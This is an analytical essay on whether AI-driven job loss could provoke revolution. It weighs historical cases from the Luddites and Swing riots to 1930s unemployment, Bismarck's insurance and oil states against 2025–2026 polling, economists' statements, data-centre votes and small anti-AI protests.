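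British history fits the theory fairly well. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced the reform that widened the vote in 1832, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament ignored proposals for further reform in the quiet 1850s, then passed one in 1867, a year after riots in London's Hyde Park. Some historians attribute the 1867 reform to party rivalry instead, since the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli may have hoped that new voters would support his party out of gratitude, though he lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that his act enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong.

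The elite can buy off a revolution only if they see it coming, and many rulers have failed to. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak. Suppose ten neighbours will each protest once enough others have started. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the second neighbour needs two others instead, only the first protests, although opinion among the ten has hardly changed. Rulers therefore can't easily tell whether a calm country is stable or whether a similarly small change could start an uprising.

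### When rising hopes are disappointed

In 1962 the American political scientist James C. Davies argued that revolution is most likely when a long improvement in people's lives ends in a sudden reversal. On a graph, living standards then look like a J lying on its side. People expect more each year, and after the reversal the gap between what they expect and what they get becomes intolerable. His examples included Russia in 1917 and Egypt in 1952.

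Korinek and Suh's simulated wages follow much the same path. If both theories are right, workers would lose their wages just when they expected the most, and promises of penthouses could make the disappointment worse.

Davies chose revolutions and looked back at what had preceded them, so he could not see how often the same pattern occurred without a revolution. Knutsen (2014), in *Income Growth and Revolutions*, ran a fairer test on 150 countries between 1919 and 2003, including years without revolutions. Revolutions occurred more often after Davies's pattern, but largely because the pattern ends in an economic crisis, and what came before the crisis added little. Low short-term growth raised the chances of both attempted and successful revolutions.

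This counts against Burry if he was imagining a revolt against successful robots, because robots that did everything would presumably bring a boom. But when economies grew in Knutsen's data, most people usually still had wages. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, suggest that recessions are dangerous because people give up less when they stop work to revolt. Someone whose wage has disappeared has no pay to give up, however fast the economy is growing.

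### Losing the strike

A strike works because idle workers cost their employer money. If a port earns $5 million a day and its dockers can close it, a ten-day strike costs the owners $50 million, and they should be willing to pay nearly that much to avoid one. If automatic cranes handle 90% of the cargo, the same strike costs $5 million, and if they handle all of it, the strike costs nothing. Ballan writes that full automation would abolish the strike "by making it meaningless". He credits strikes and the threat of them with the weekend, the eight-hour day and laws against child labour. He ranks them above the vote because elections are only periodic and governments can neutralise the vote.

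The power to strike could, however, peak shortly before it disappears. If the automated port still needs a few technicians, they can close it by themselves. But very few people would have that power, and technicians on record pay might not want to risk their jobs for dockers who had already lost theirs.

American dockworkers used their bargaining power while they still had it. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed the ports on the east and Gulf coasts for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their final contract also restricted automation.

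Unemployed people, who cannot strike, have sometimes won concessions too. In January 1935 the British government introduced new rates of unemployment assistance that cut many families' payments. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in South Wales, and within weeks ministers let families keep the old rate if it was higher. This is imperfect evidence, because employed miners, who could have struck, marched beside the unemployed.

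In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a promised cheque is less believable when the threat behind it recurs only rarely. This gives workers another reason to secure their share before they lose the power to strike.

### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites, whose name now stands for hatred of technology, were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they smashed about 1,000 knitting frames in the first year. The knitting frame had been invented more than 200 years earlier, and the knitters' main complaints were low pay and employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings. War with France had also closed export markets, and bread was very expensive. In Yorkshire, however, cloth finishers attacked machines that were replacing them.

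Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. Judges at York had 17 men hanged in January 1813. The Luddites won no money or votes and did not bring down the government. In the terms of the owners' table, the elite paid for enough human guards to put down the revolt.

The Captain Swing riots of 1830 are better evidence about machines, because economists have been able to compare places that had threshing machines with places that didn't. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which meant beating grain loose from the husk by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. The riots began in Kent in August and spread to 45 counties. Labourers burned barns, smashed machines and sent threatening letters in the name of an invented leader, Captain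 Swing.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) mat. ches threshing machines recorded in farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers with more than 3,000 riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That comparison could mislead because, for instance, farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew mostly on light soils, so parishes with light soil got more machines for a reason unrelated to the labourers' mood. These parishes had no more unrest than others before 1830, but many more riots in 1830.

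By this method, each recorded machine caused more than six riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably too high because many machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a published advertisement for one. If the records contain about one machine in nine, each actual machine caused roughly 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect but a believable one.

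Machines led to much less rioting where labourers had another way to make a living. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in distant ones. It was also weaker where villagers could still keep a cow on common land. Other work may help explain why the United States lost far more farm work without a revolution. Agriculture employed about a third of American workers in 1910 and about 4% in 1970, but factories and offices were hiring. If machines could do every job, displaced workers would have no other jobs to move to, which is the best historical reason to take Burry seriously.

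Still, about three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. Winter unemployment was modestly higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6% compared with 5.5% elsewhere. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also helped set off the riots. The army put them down, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though most of those condemned were not executed.

The riots helped to bring reform, but mostly for people other than the rioters. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and found that voters with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Unrest seems to have influenced members of Parliament less. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines their vote on the reform bill in March 1831 and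 finds that peaceful campaigning mattered a good deal, unrest in towns had some influence and unrest in the countryside had none.

The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class but left about 23 million people without it. Two years later, the new Parliament made poor relief harsher. Most farm labourers didn't get the vote until 1884, and Britain paid its first old-age pensions in 1909, when a labourer who was 20 during the riots would have been 99.

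### Sixty years of slow wages

Early industrial Britain is the usual precedent for an economy that grows while its workers gain little. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of Manchester in the 1840s. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Profits took a growing share of income and paid for new factories. Over the next 60 years, wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%, which closed most of the gap.

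Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' living standards rose slowly, but finds in newer data that labour's share of income hardly fell and that profits grew at the expense of landowners. The disagreement is partly about prices. Cotton cloth became much cheaper and food did not, so a weaver's wage could keep up with the value of what the country produced while buying little more food for his family. Crafts also points out that such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

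Household living standards matter more than national output for forecasting revolution, and the two historians largely agree about living standards. Britain had two generations of disappointing wages, along with the Luddites, the Swing riots and the Chartists, but no revolution. The Chartists, a mass movement, collected more than three million signatures for universal male suffrage in 1842, and Parliament rejected their petition. France had revolutions in 1830 and 1848 with far fewer machines, which suggests that the strength of the government mattered more than the spread of technology.

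### Budget cuts, robots and votes

A cut in the payment would hurt most people who depended on a universal high income more than a new machine would. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth studied how people responded to such losses in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. They counted the riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the *New York Times*. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3% of national output, and about four when it fell by 5% or more.

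A slump can cause both budget cuts and anger, so Ponticelli and Voth looked for cuts that had another cause. Because governments tend to copy their neighbours, the two researchers used spending decisions in nearby countries the year before to predict each country's cuts. The predicted cuts also led to more unrest. Tax rises had little effect. People often protested before they had lost anything. In France in 1995, for example, most of the strikes and marches came in the weeks after the government announced its cuts.

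The increase was mainly in riots, demonstrations and general strikes, although political assassinations also became more frequent as the cuts grew. Attempts to overthrow a government averaged one per country every 18 years, including the five in Germany in 1923. Ponticelli and Voth's findings therefore support a forecast of unrest well, but offer very little support for a forecast of revolution.

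Their results also suggest that a high income would not end the danger of unrest. In an economy ten times as large as today's, paying every American adult $100,000 would cost about 8% of output. Halving the payment would cut spending by 4% of output, which is within the range of cuts that roughly doubled unrest in Europe.

Studies have found that industrial robots affect how people vote. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American districts by how many robots their industries had installed. A district with many car workers, for example, counts as highly exposed because car factories use the most robots. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in exposed districts, and the researchers estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero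 Stanig found that exposure to robots also raised support for the radical right in western Europe.

People who still have a job to lose may be the most inclined to vote for radical parties. Thomas Kurer followed European workers over time and found that those who kept routine jobs turned towards right-wing populists, while those who lost their jobs were more likely to stop voting. A radical vote can lead to large changes in policy, but it works through the existing political system. That makes it closer to a substitute for revolution than to a small revolution, unless the elected party goes on to dismantle the system.

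### Mass unemployment in the 1930s

Unemployment in the United States reached about 25% in 1933, six times the present rate. Unrest was widespread. In 1932 police and company guards shot dead hunger marchers outside a Ford factory near Detroit, and the army drove thousands of unemployed veterans out of Washington, where they had camped to demand early payment of a bonus for their service. But the Communist candidate for president got about 0.3% of the vote that November. Franklin Roosevelt won easily and introduced public jobs, a right to organise unions and, in 1935, Social Security. The veterans got their bonus in 1936.

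More than a fifth of insured British workers were unemployed in 1932, and their response was milder still. A new government had cut unemployment benefit by 10% the year before and then won one of the largest majorities in British history. The British fascists never won a seat in Parliament, and the Communists won only one in the 1935 election. Existing benefits presumably helped limit unrest, since even a reduced payment kept most families fed. Long unemployment also wore people down. When the villagers of Marienthal, in Austria, lost their factory work, they became too listless to revolt.

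Germany is the obvious objection to these two cases. About 30% of its workers were unemployed in 1932, after two years of severe spending cuts, and the Nazis won 37% of the vote that July. Within a year Hitler had destroyed the constitution. Historians disagree about whether to call that a revolution, because the president appointed him legally, but a political order certainly fell, with the help of a mass movement. Unemployed Germans were more likely to vote Communist. Many Nazi voters had jobs, shops or farms and feared losing them, much like Kurer's routine workers.

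The United States, Britain and Germany had similar slumps but very different outcomes. American and British democracy was old, and most people accepted its results. The German republic was only 14 years old in 1932, and many of its judges, generals and voters had never wanted it. Mass unemployment seems able to topple a weak political order, but it did not topple a strong one even at 25%. Anyone who forecasts that AI will cause a revolution in the United States therefore also has to argue that American institutions are now more like Germany's in 1932.

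### Bismarck's social insurance

Between 1883 and 1889, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced public insurance for illness, accidents and old age, hoping to prevent a revolt by winning workers away from the socialists. He combined this insurance with repression under a law of 1878 that banned socialist organisations and newspapers.

Bismarck's insurance failed as an election strategy because it helped the socialist party. *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting, 2025) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how the vote changed among people the reform affected with how it changed among others over the same years. Kersting attributes the socialists' gains to their putting more weight on practical reform and becoming the party that voters associated with it. Nobody had measured the effect before, according to the Berlin School of Economics' *How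 Bismarck's Welfare Reform Boosted Support for the Socialist Movement*.

The socialists changed too. They had voted against all three insurance laws, but *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008) describes how, by 1914, tens of thousands of workers and party members held posts in the insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies. Macmillan's textbook *The German Empire* notes that the party became the largest in parliament in 1912 while giving up its revolutionary aims. So the insurance may have prevented a revolution in a way Bismarck did not intend, by giving his enemies a role in running it. Germany did have a revolution in November 1918, 35 years after the first of his laws, when it had lost a world war.

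### Oil states

Oil states come closer to a universal high income than Bismarck did, because their governments can support citizens without taxing them much. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rent from a resource instead of on their people's work. Ballan draws on this literature, which Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani began in the 1980s, to argue that a government has less reason to answer to its citizens when it doesn't need their money. Under universal high income, citizens would need the government's money, and officials could punish a protester by reviewing her eligibility.

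If Ballan is right, the cheques would make revolution less likely. Knutsen's statistics are weakly consistent with this. He found some evidence that richer countries have fewer attempted revolutions, but the result was fragile and may have come from oil income specifically. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian.

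Rulers believe that payments help prevent revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, and its monarchy survived. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, plus free basic food for more than a year. Protesters still stormed its parliament in November, and the prime minister resigned, but the ruling family stayed in power. Three days before a planned protest, Bahrain promised every family 1,000 dinars. The uprising went ahead, and the government crushed it with help from Saudi troops. Libya also had a great deal of oil, but rebels overthrew its ruler with help from NATO aircraft.

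The Shah of Iran lost power in early 1979 despite years of enormous oil income and the concessions he offered as protests grew in 1978. The most important strike of the revolution was by oil workers, who stopped most of the country's exports. Oil was supposed to free the state from needing its people, but the industry still depended on workers who could strike, whereas robots would have kept the oil flowing.

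More recently, two subsidy cuts in Iran came close to testing whether payment should come first. When the government replaced its subsidies with cash in 2010, it put the first payments into people's bank accounts before it raised prices, and there was little unrest. In November 2019 it raised fuel prices overnight and began paying compensation a few days later. Protests broke out across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The order of events can't fully explain the difference, because the economy was in much worse shape in 2019 and people had learned by then how quickly inflation could erode a cash payment.

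### Which came first

Set side by side, the cases do not follow one order:

| Case | When the rich or the government shared | Revolution in that country |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | They did not | No |
| Swing riots, 1830 | After unrest: votes for the middle class in 1832 | No |
| France, 1848 | After revolution: votes for all men and public jobs for the unemployed | Yes, first |
| Germany, 1880s | Before serious revolt: social insurance | In 1918, after a lost war |
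| Russia, 1917 | After revolution: land for peasants | Yes, first |
| Sweden, 1918 | After mass protests: full voting rights | No |
| United States, 1930s | After unrest: public jobs and Social Security | No |
| South Korea and Taiwan, around 1950 | Before serious revolt: land for farmers | No |
| Kuwait, 2011 | Before the largest protests: cash and food | No |

Revolution came first in two of these nine cases. In the others, governments mostly shared after unrest or in fear of it. A milder version of Burry's forecast, "there will be unrest first", would fit these cases much better. Where revolution came first, the sharing did not always last. France's new government closed its workshops for the unemployed in June 1848, and thousands died in the uprising that followed.

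However, two out of nine can't be treated as a probability, because historians write about places where something happened. Any such list leaves out the many towns where workers complained about new machines and moved away. It also leaves out most peasant revolts, nearly all of which failed. Caprettini and Voth's parishes and Knutsen's 150 countries are better guides because they include the places and years in which nothing happened, which were by far the most common in both.

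A revolution in one country can also lead governments elsewhere to share power or wealth. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany led to democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan broke up large estates after seeing the Communists win in China. Burry did not name a country, so he would arguably be right if a revolution in Bangladesh, for example, frightened Congress into sending cheques to Americans.

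Whether relief or revolt comes first in any future case may depend on how quickly jobs and wages disappear and how quickly governments respond. American relief took about four years to arrive after the crash of 1929, and British farm labourers waited for decades. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse in about three years, so relief that took as long as it did in 1930s America would arrive about a year late.

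But governments can now move much faster than that. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, the quickest loss of jobs on record. In late March, Congress agreed to pay most adults $1,200 and add $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later. No revolt over lost work had forced Congress to act, and the Senate passed the bill 96 to 0. However, people expected the jobs to come back, and the government borrowed the money, so the owners of capital did not have to give anything up. A universal high income would have to continue after lawmakers knew the jobs were gone for good, and somebody would have to pay for it.

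## Polls, expert opinion, votes and protest in 2025 and 2026

How quickly a democracy responds to lost jobs depends partly on what its voters expect and ask for. By late 2026 most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most wanted the government to act. They mainly wanted the government to provide new jobs, whereas Musk had promised an income that would make jobs unnecessary.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

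In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% two years earlier, and 5% expected more. The share expecting fewer rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, and YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% expected fewer jobs.

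In autumn 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Gallup surveyed 3,297 adults by post, and 73% already predicted that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Pew worded its question differently, but a large majority has clearly expected job losses for nine years.

People are much less pessimistic about their own jobs. Between 2023 and early 2026, only about 3% to 4% of workers told Gallup that their job was very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year before.

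Small changes in the wording of a poll question can produce strange results. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests campaign messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 people whether they were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), found that 52% said yes, compared with 56% when the question added "because of artificial intelligence". Anyone who loses a job because of AI has also lost a job, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Naming a cause probably makes the loss easier to imagine.

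In January, the same firm found that 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the "future development" of AI. These results are compatible, since someone can expect AI to develop well and still expect it to harm society.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI that chose their respondents at random. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the size of the gap depended on the question. In Pew's survey, which let people say they were equally concerned and excited, only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac's, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 55% expected more harm than good.

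The public seems to accept some of Musk's forecast of a richer economy but to doubt that everyone will benefit. In October 2026, Axios and the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). In a poll by Harris and the Milken Institute that Fortune (2026) reported in May, 68% of business leaders and 27% of workers expected to be better off in five years.

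### Guaranteed income and guaranteed jobs

Support for a basic income ranges from 17% to 62%, depending on the question. The table compares six polls. The lowest result from a simple yes-or-no question came from an NPR and Marist poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Just 26% of American voters support a universal basic income*. The highest came from a Heartland Institute and Rasmussen poll, reported by The Western Journal. Data for Progress and the polling firm Verasight published their own figures, Verasight in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

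| Poll | What it offered | Support for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| NPR/Marist, 2019 | $1,000 a month for American adults | 26% |
| Gallup, 2017 | A basic income to help people who lose jobs to AI | 48% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | A basic income funded by a tax on AI companies | 59% |
| Heartland/Rasmussen | A basic income for every American, funded by a tax on technology companies | 62% |
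| Verasight, June 2026 | An AI dividend for everyone, on a list where people could tick several policies | 40% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | A choice between direct income, new jobs and no intervention | 17% |

Support for a basic income was higher when pollsters presented it as a response to AI, and higher still when AI companies would pay for it. However, much of that support may be for taxing the companies. When Data for Progress asked about four uses of the same tax, basic income was the least popular. Job training and job creation each had 74% support, and larger unemployment benefits had 70%.

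Data for Progress is progressive and Heartland favours free markets, so their similar results are more convincing than either would be alone. They suggest that a majority would accept a basic income if companies paid for it. But when Blue Rose's poll made people choose one option, 54% wanted the government to ensure that displaced workers had new jobs, and 17% chose direct income. More than 17% would probably have accepted direct income, since people who liked both options had to pick one.

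Attitudes to existing welfare also make it harder to win support for an unconditional payment. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked more than 2,000 adults whether people who are not disabled should have to work or look for work to qualify for welfare. According to the Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn’t Gotten the Memo* (2026), 75% said yes and 22% said no. The article presents the result as bad news for Musk, but "welfare" suggests help for a few poor people. Voters might judge a payment they received themselves differently, as Alaskans seem to with their oil dividend.

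The poll closest to Musk's scenario appears in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, by Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden. Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Even among young respondents, who were more enthusiastic than most, fewer than 30% thought being free to pursue their interests would be a good thing. Respondents generally preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income. Asked who should own the machines, they most often said every citizen should have an equal share.

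CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a similar preference for guaranteed jobs in a global survey, although the jobs in that question came with shorter hours and better conditions. Under full automation, a machine could do any guaranteed job more cheaply, and the government would pay the difference. People may still be right to want a guaranteed job, given how much the Austrian job guarantee helped its participants.

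Voters are open to many other policies. CSAIP, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people with Blue Rose. Respondents read short arguments for and against each policy and then had to take a side. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents, and that those on work and training did best. CSAIP cautions that a popular policy may be too small for the problem.

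### Whether people believe the promise

Musk's forecast is less reassuring because many people distrust leaders who make such promises. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people whether they trusted statements about AI from leaders in government and the technology industry. When the leaders said that AI would create productivity "that benefits everyone", 36% trusted the statement and 56% distrusted it. When they said that AI would not cause widespread job losses, 26% trusted the statement and 67% did not. The question combined politicians with technology executives, so the results don't show which of them people distrust.

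Musk was unpopular before the exchange. In April 2025, UMass Amherst pollsters asked Americans to rate him from 0 to 100, and he averaged 37, down from 42 the previous October. In the same poll, 56% thought billionaires threatened democracy.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a promise prevents a revolt only if people believe it. Most Americans doubt that the benefits will reach everyone, and 79% of respondents in Blue Rose's poll were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers. This distrust makes Musk's peaceful outcome harder to reach, but it doesn't make revolution likely, because people can vote for someone else instead of revolting.

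### What economists expect

Economists are less worried than the public about the number of jobs. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on employment. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen economists are too few to represent the profession.

A larger survey found that economists expected much better AI without much more growth. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the average economist saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, with AI independently doing tasks that take skilled people days. Their median growth forecast was still only 2.5% a year. AI had made some of that progress by November 2026, when the best agent completed two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The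 economists may therefore have expected the technology too late, but they could still be right that it affects the whole economy slowly.

Daron Acemoglu has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, but he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that it would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. In the United States that is about 16 million jobs, or 130,000 a month if spread evenly. The monthly figure would be ten times the number of job cuts that employers now blame on AI, but less than a tenth of ordinary monthly layoffs. The economy replaces most of the jobs it loses in an ordinary month, so the effect on employment would depend heavily on whether it could also replace these.

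### The economists' letter

On 13 July 2026, eleven days after Musk's post, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham released the statement "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later, it had nearly 2,000 signatories (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

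In the four-sentence statement, the signers say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

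They include no call for a basic income, a tax or a pause in development, and they do not mention revolt. Their vagueness allowed both the left-wing economist Paul Krugman and the conservative historian Niall Ferguson to sign. It also limits what the signatures prove. Two hundred people agreed that AI *may* become much more powerful, but someone who put the chance at 10% could honestly agree with that.

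John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and he thought steering had destroyed nuclear power. Acemoglu, who signed, replied that AI companies were already steering towards replacing people, so the technology needed a new direction. Cochrane's objection is strong against rules about what AI may do, but weaker against conditional plans to support people, such as Bores's AI dividend.

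The signers also admit how little they know. "We are driving in the fog," Cunningham said in the organisers' release, though Lichtenberg (2026) attributed the remark to Korinek. Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. He is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, and the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI also signed. Their signatures are weaker evidence than those of academics with no commercial interest in AI.

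### Dalio, Dimon, Yang and Bezos

Several well-known people have made forecasts like Burry's, but none goes as far. The investor Ray Dalio predicted "a limited number of winners and a bunch of losers" on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, according to *Ray Dalio calls for wealth ‘redistribution policy’* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He expected the top 1% to 10% to gain far more than others and warned of "great conflicts". He wanted redistribution but thought money alone would not be enough, because "uselessness and money may not be a great combination". His worry about uselessness matches what Musk said in Dubai in 2017 and what most Americans tell pollsters about work.

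Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI might move too fast for society. He expected civil unrest if two million truck drivers lost well-paid jobs at once, and he wanted companies and governments to prevent it by introducing such changes gradually.

Andrew Yang, who campaigned for president in 2020 on a basic income of $1,000 a month, made a similar prediction about truck drivers in 2018, saying that self-driving vehicles would be enough to cause riots. Most trucks still have drivers, so this remains untested. In March 2026 he appeared on a podcast by Diamandis, the entrepreneur who had asked Musk about money. Yang said that basic income "would probably have to come first", as a step towards a high income, and that he could not see how to reach a high income without a major political realignment.

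The podcast's summary also attributes a warning of "rampant social unrest" to Yang, but in the transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *UBI Before UHI, Solving Job Loss, and the Future of Work* (2026), one of the hosts says it. Yang thought it very unlikely that the government would manage to act, and hoped that rich people would start local payments with donations of $100 million or $500 million. At $1,000 a month, $500 million would support about 42,000 people for a year, so a donation of that size could fund a good demonstration but not nationwide payments.

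In the same recording, at the beginning of 2026, Diamandis asked Musk how the world could get universal high income instead of social unrest. Musk answered that it would have both, and when a host asked whether that was his prediction, he said it seemed likely. His July post left out this prediction. Musk and Burry may therefore agree that there will be unrest and disagree only about whether it will become a revolution and whether the high income will arrive.

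Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, reportedly expects a shortage of labour. The reasoning behind such a forecast is that if AI helps each worker do more, many more projects become worth starting, and employers compete for people to run them. Palihapitiya made a similar argument to Axios in June, but it holds only while the projects still need people. A shortage should also raise wages, but in late 2026 an hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. Bezos owns a large stake in Amazon, which uses more than a million robots, so he too gains if people aren't afraid of automation.

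### Votes and laws

Voters have acted most clearly on data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on them, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry on nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results fit a September poll of 1,000 people. *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026) reports that 11% supported an AI data centre in their community and 65% opposed one. Among Republicans, 18% were in favour and 52% were opposed.

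People gave pollsters reasons for opposing data centres such as the use of natural resources, local disruption, electricity bills and distrust of AI. Job loss was not among the main reasons, so the votes are poor evidence of a revolt against automation. But they do give ordinary people some bargaining power that does not depend on their labour. An AI company that needs no workers still needs land, electricity and permits, and a town can refuse them. One town's refusal does the company little harm because it can build somewhere else, but refusals by many states would do it a great deal of harm. Guggenheim reported that by July a national moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream idea among Democrats in Congress.

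Candidates of both parties also campaigned on job losses from AI and on data centres in the midterm elections held on the same day, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The AI policy publication *Transformer* judged that AI decided few races, but that groups campaigning for AI safety did well while the industry's groups did poorly. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

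Several politicians have proposed sharing the wealth from AI. Besides Sanders's bill for a public stake in AI companies, Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxing AI to pay for health care and education, and Trump has said that a government stake would make the public "very rich". But the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in 2025, tightened the requirements for public benefits. The Washington Examiner article notes that it requires more adults to work, train or do community service to receive Medicaid or food stamps.

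*Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026) says that Republicans responded to the spread of guaranteed-income pilots by trying to ban them. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had passed bans by 2024, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked a programme in the Houston area that year. These programmes made small payments to poor people, and opposition might weaken if middle-class voters needed the money too. But a universal high income would have to pass through many of the same institutions.

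### Protest and violence

Protest against AI companies has mostly been small and peaceful. In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Members of Stop AI have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. Their main fear is that AI will escape human control, though many also mention jobs.

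There has been some violence too. In June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles set fire to several Waymo robotaxis, though the protests were about immigration raids rather than automation. In April 2026 someone fired at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. A few days later a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect had written about AI causing human extinction.

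None of these attackers is known to have lost a job to AI. The violence is serious for its victims, and one killing could change the politics quickly, but it involved very few people and no organisation capable of challenging a government. Far more people have used elections, local planning rules and the courts. So far the response to AI looks like reform through institutions, with a small amount of early unrest. Both the reform efforts and the unrest have more to do with data centres and AI safety than with lost wages.

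### Why polls are weak evidence about revolution

Polls measure attitudes, but a revolution depends on what people do once they see others acting. In the earlier example of ten neighbours, a pollster would find ten unhappy people whether one or all of them would go on to protest. Americans can safely criticise their government to a pollster, so they have less reason to hide their opinions than people in a dictatorship do. But most of them have never had to decide whether to join an uprising, and they may not know what they would do.

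A minority large enough to bring down a government could also be too small for an ordinary poll to measure well. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that hardly any government has survived a peaceful campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. That would be about 12 million people in the United States, but only 35 in a sample of 1,000. Polls that let anyone sign up can easily be wrong by more than 3.5 percentage points. Roser cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. In a similar poll about revolution, careless answers might look like support from millions of people.

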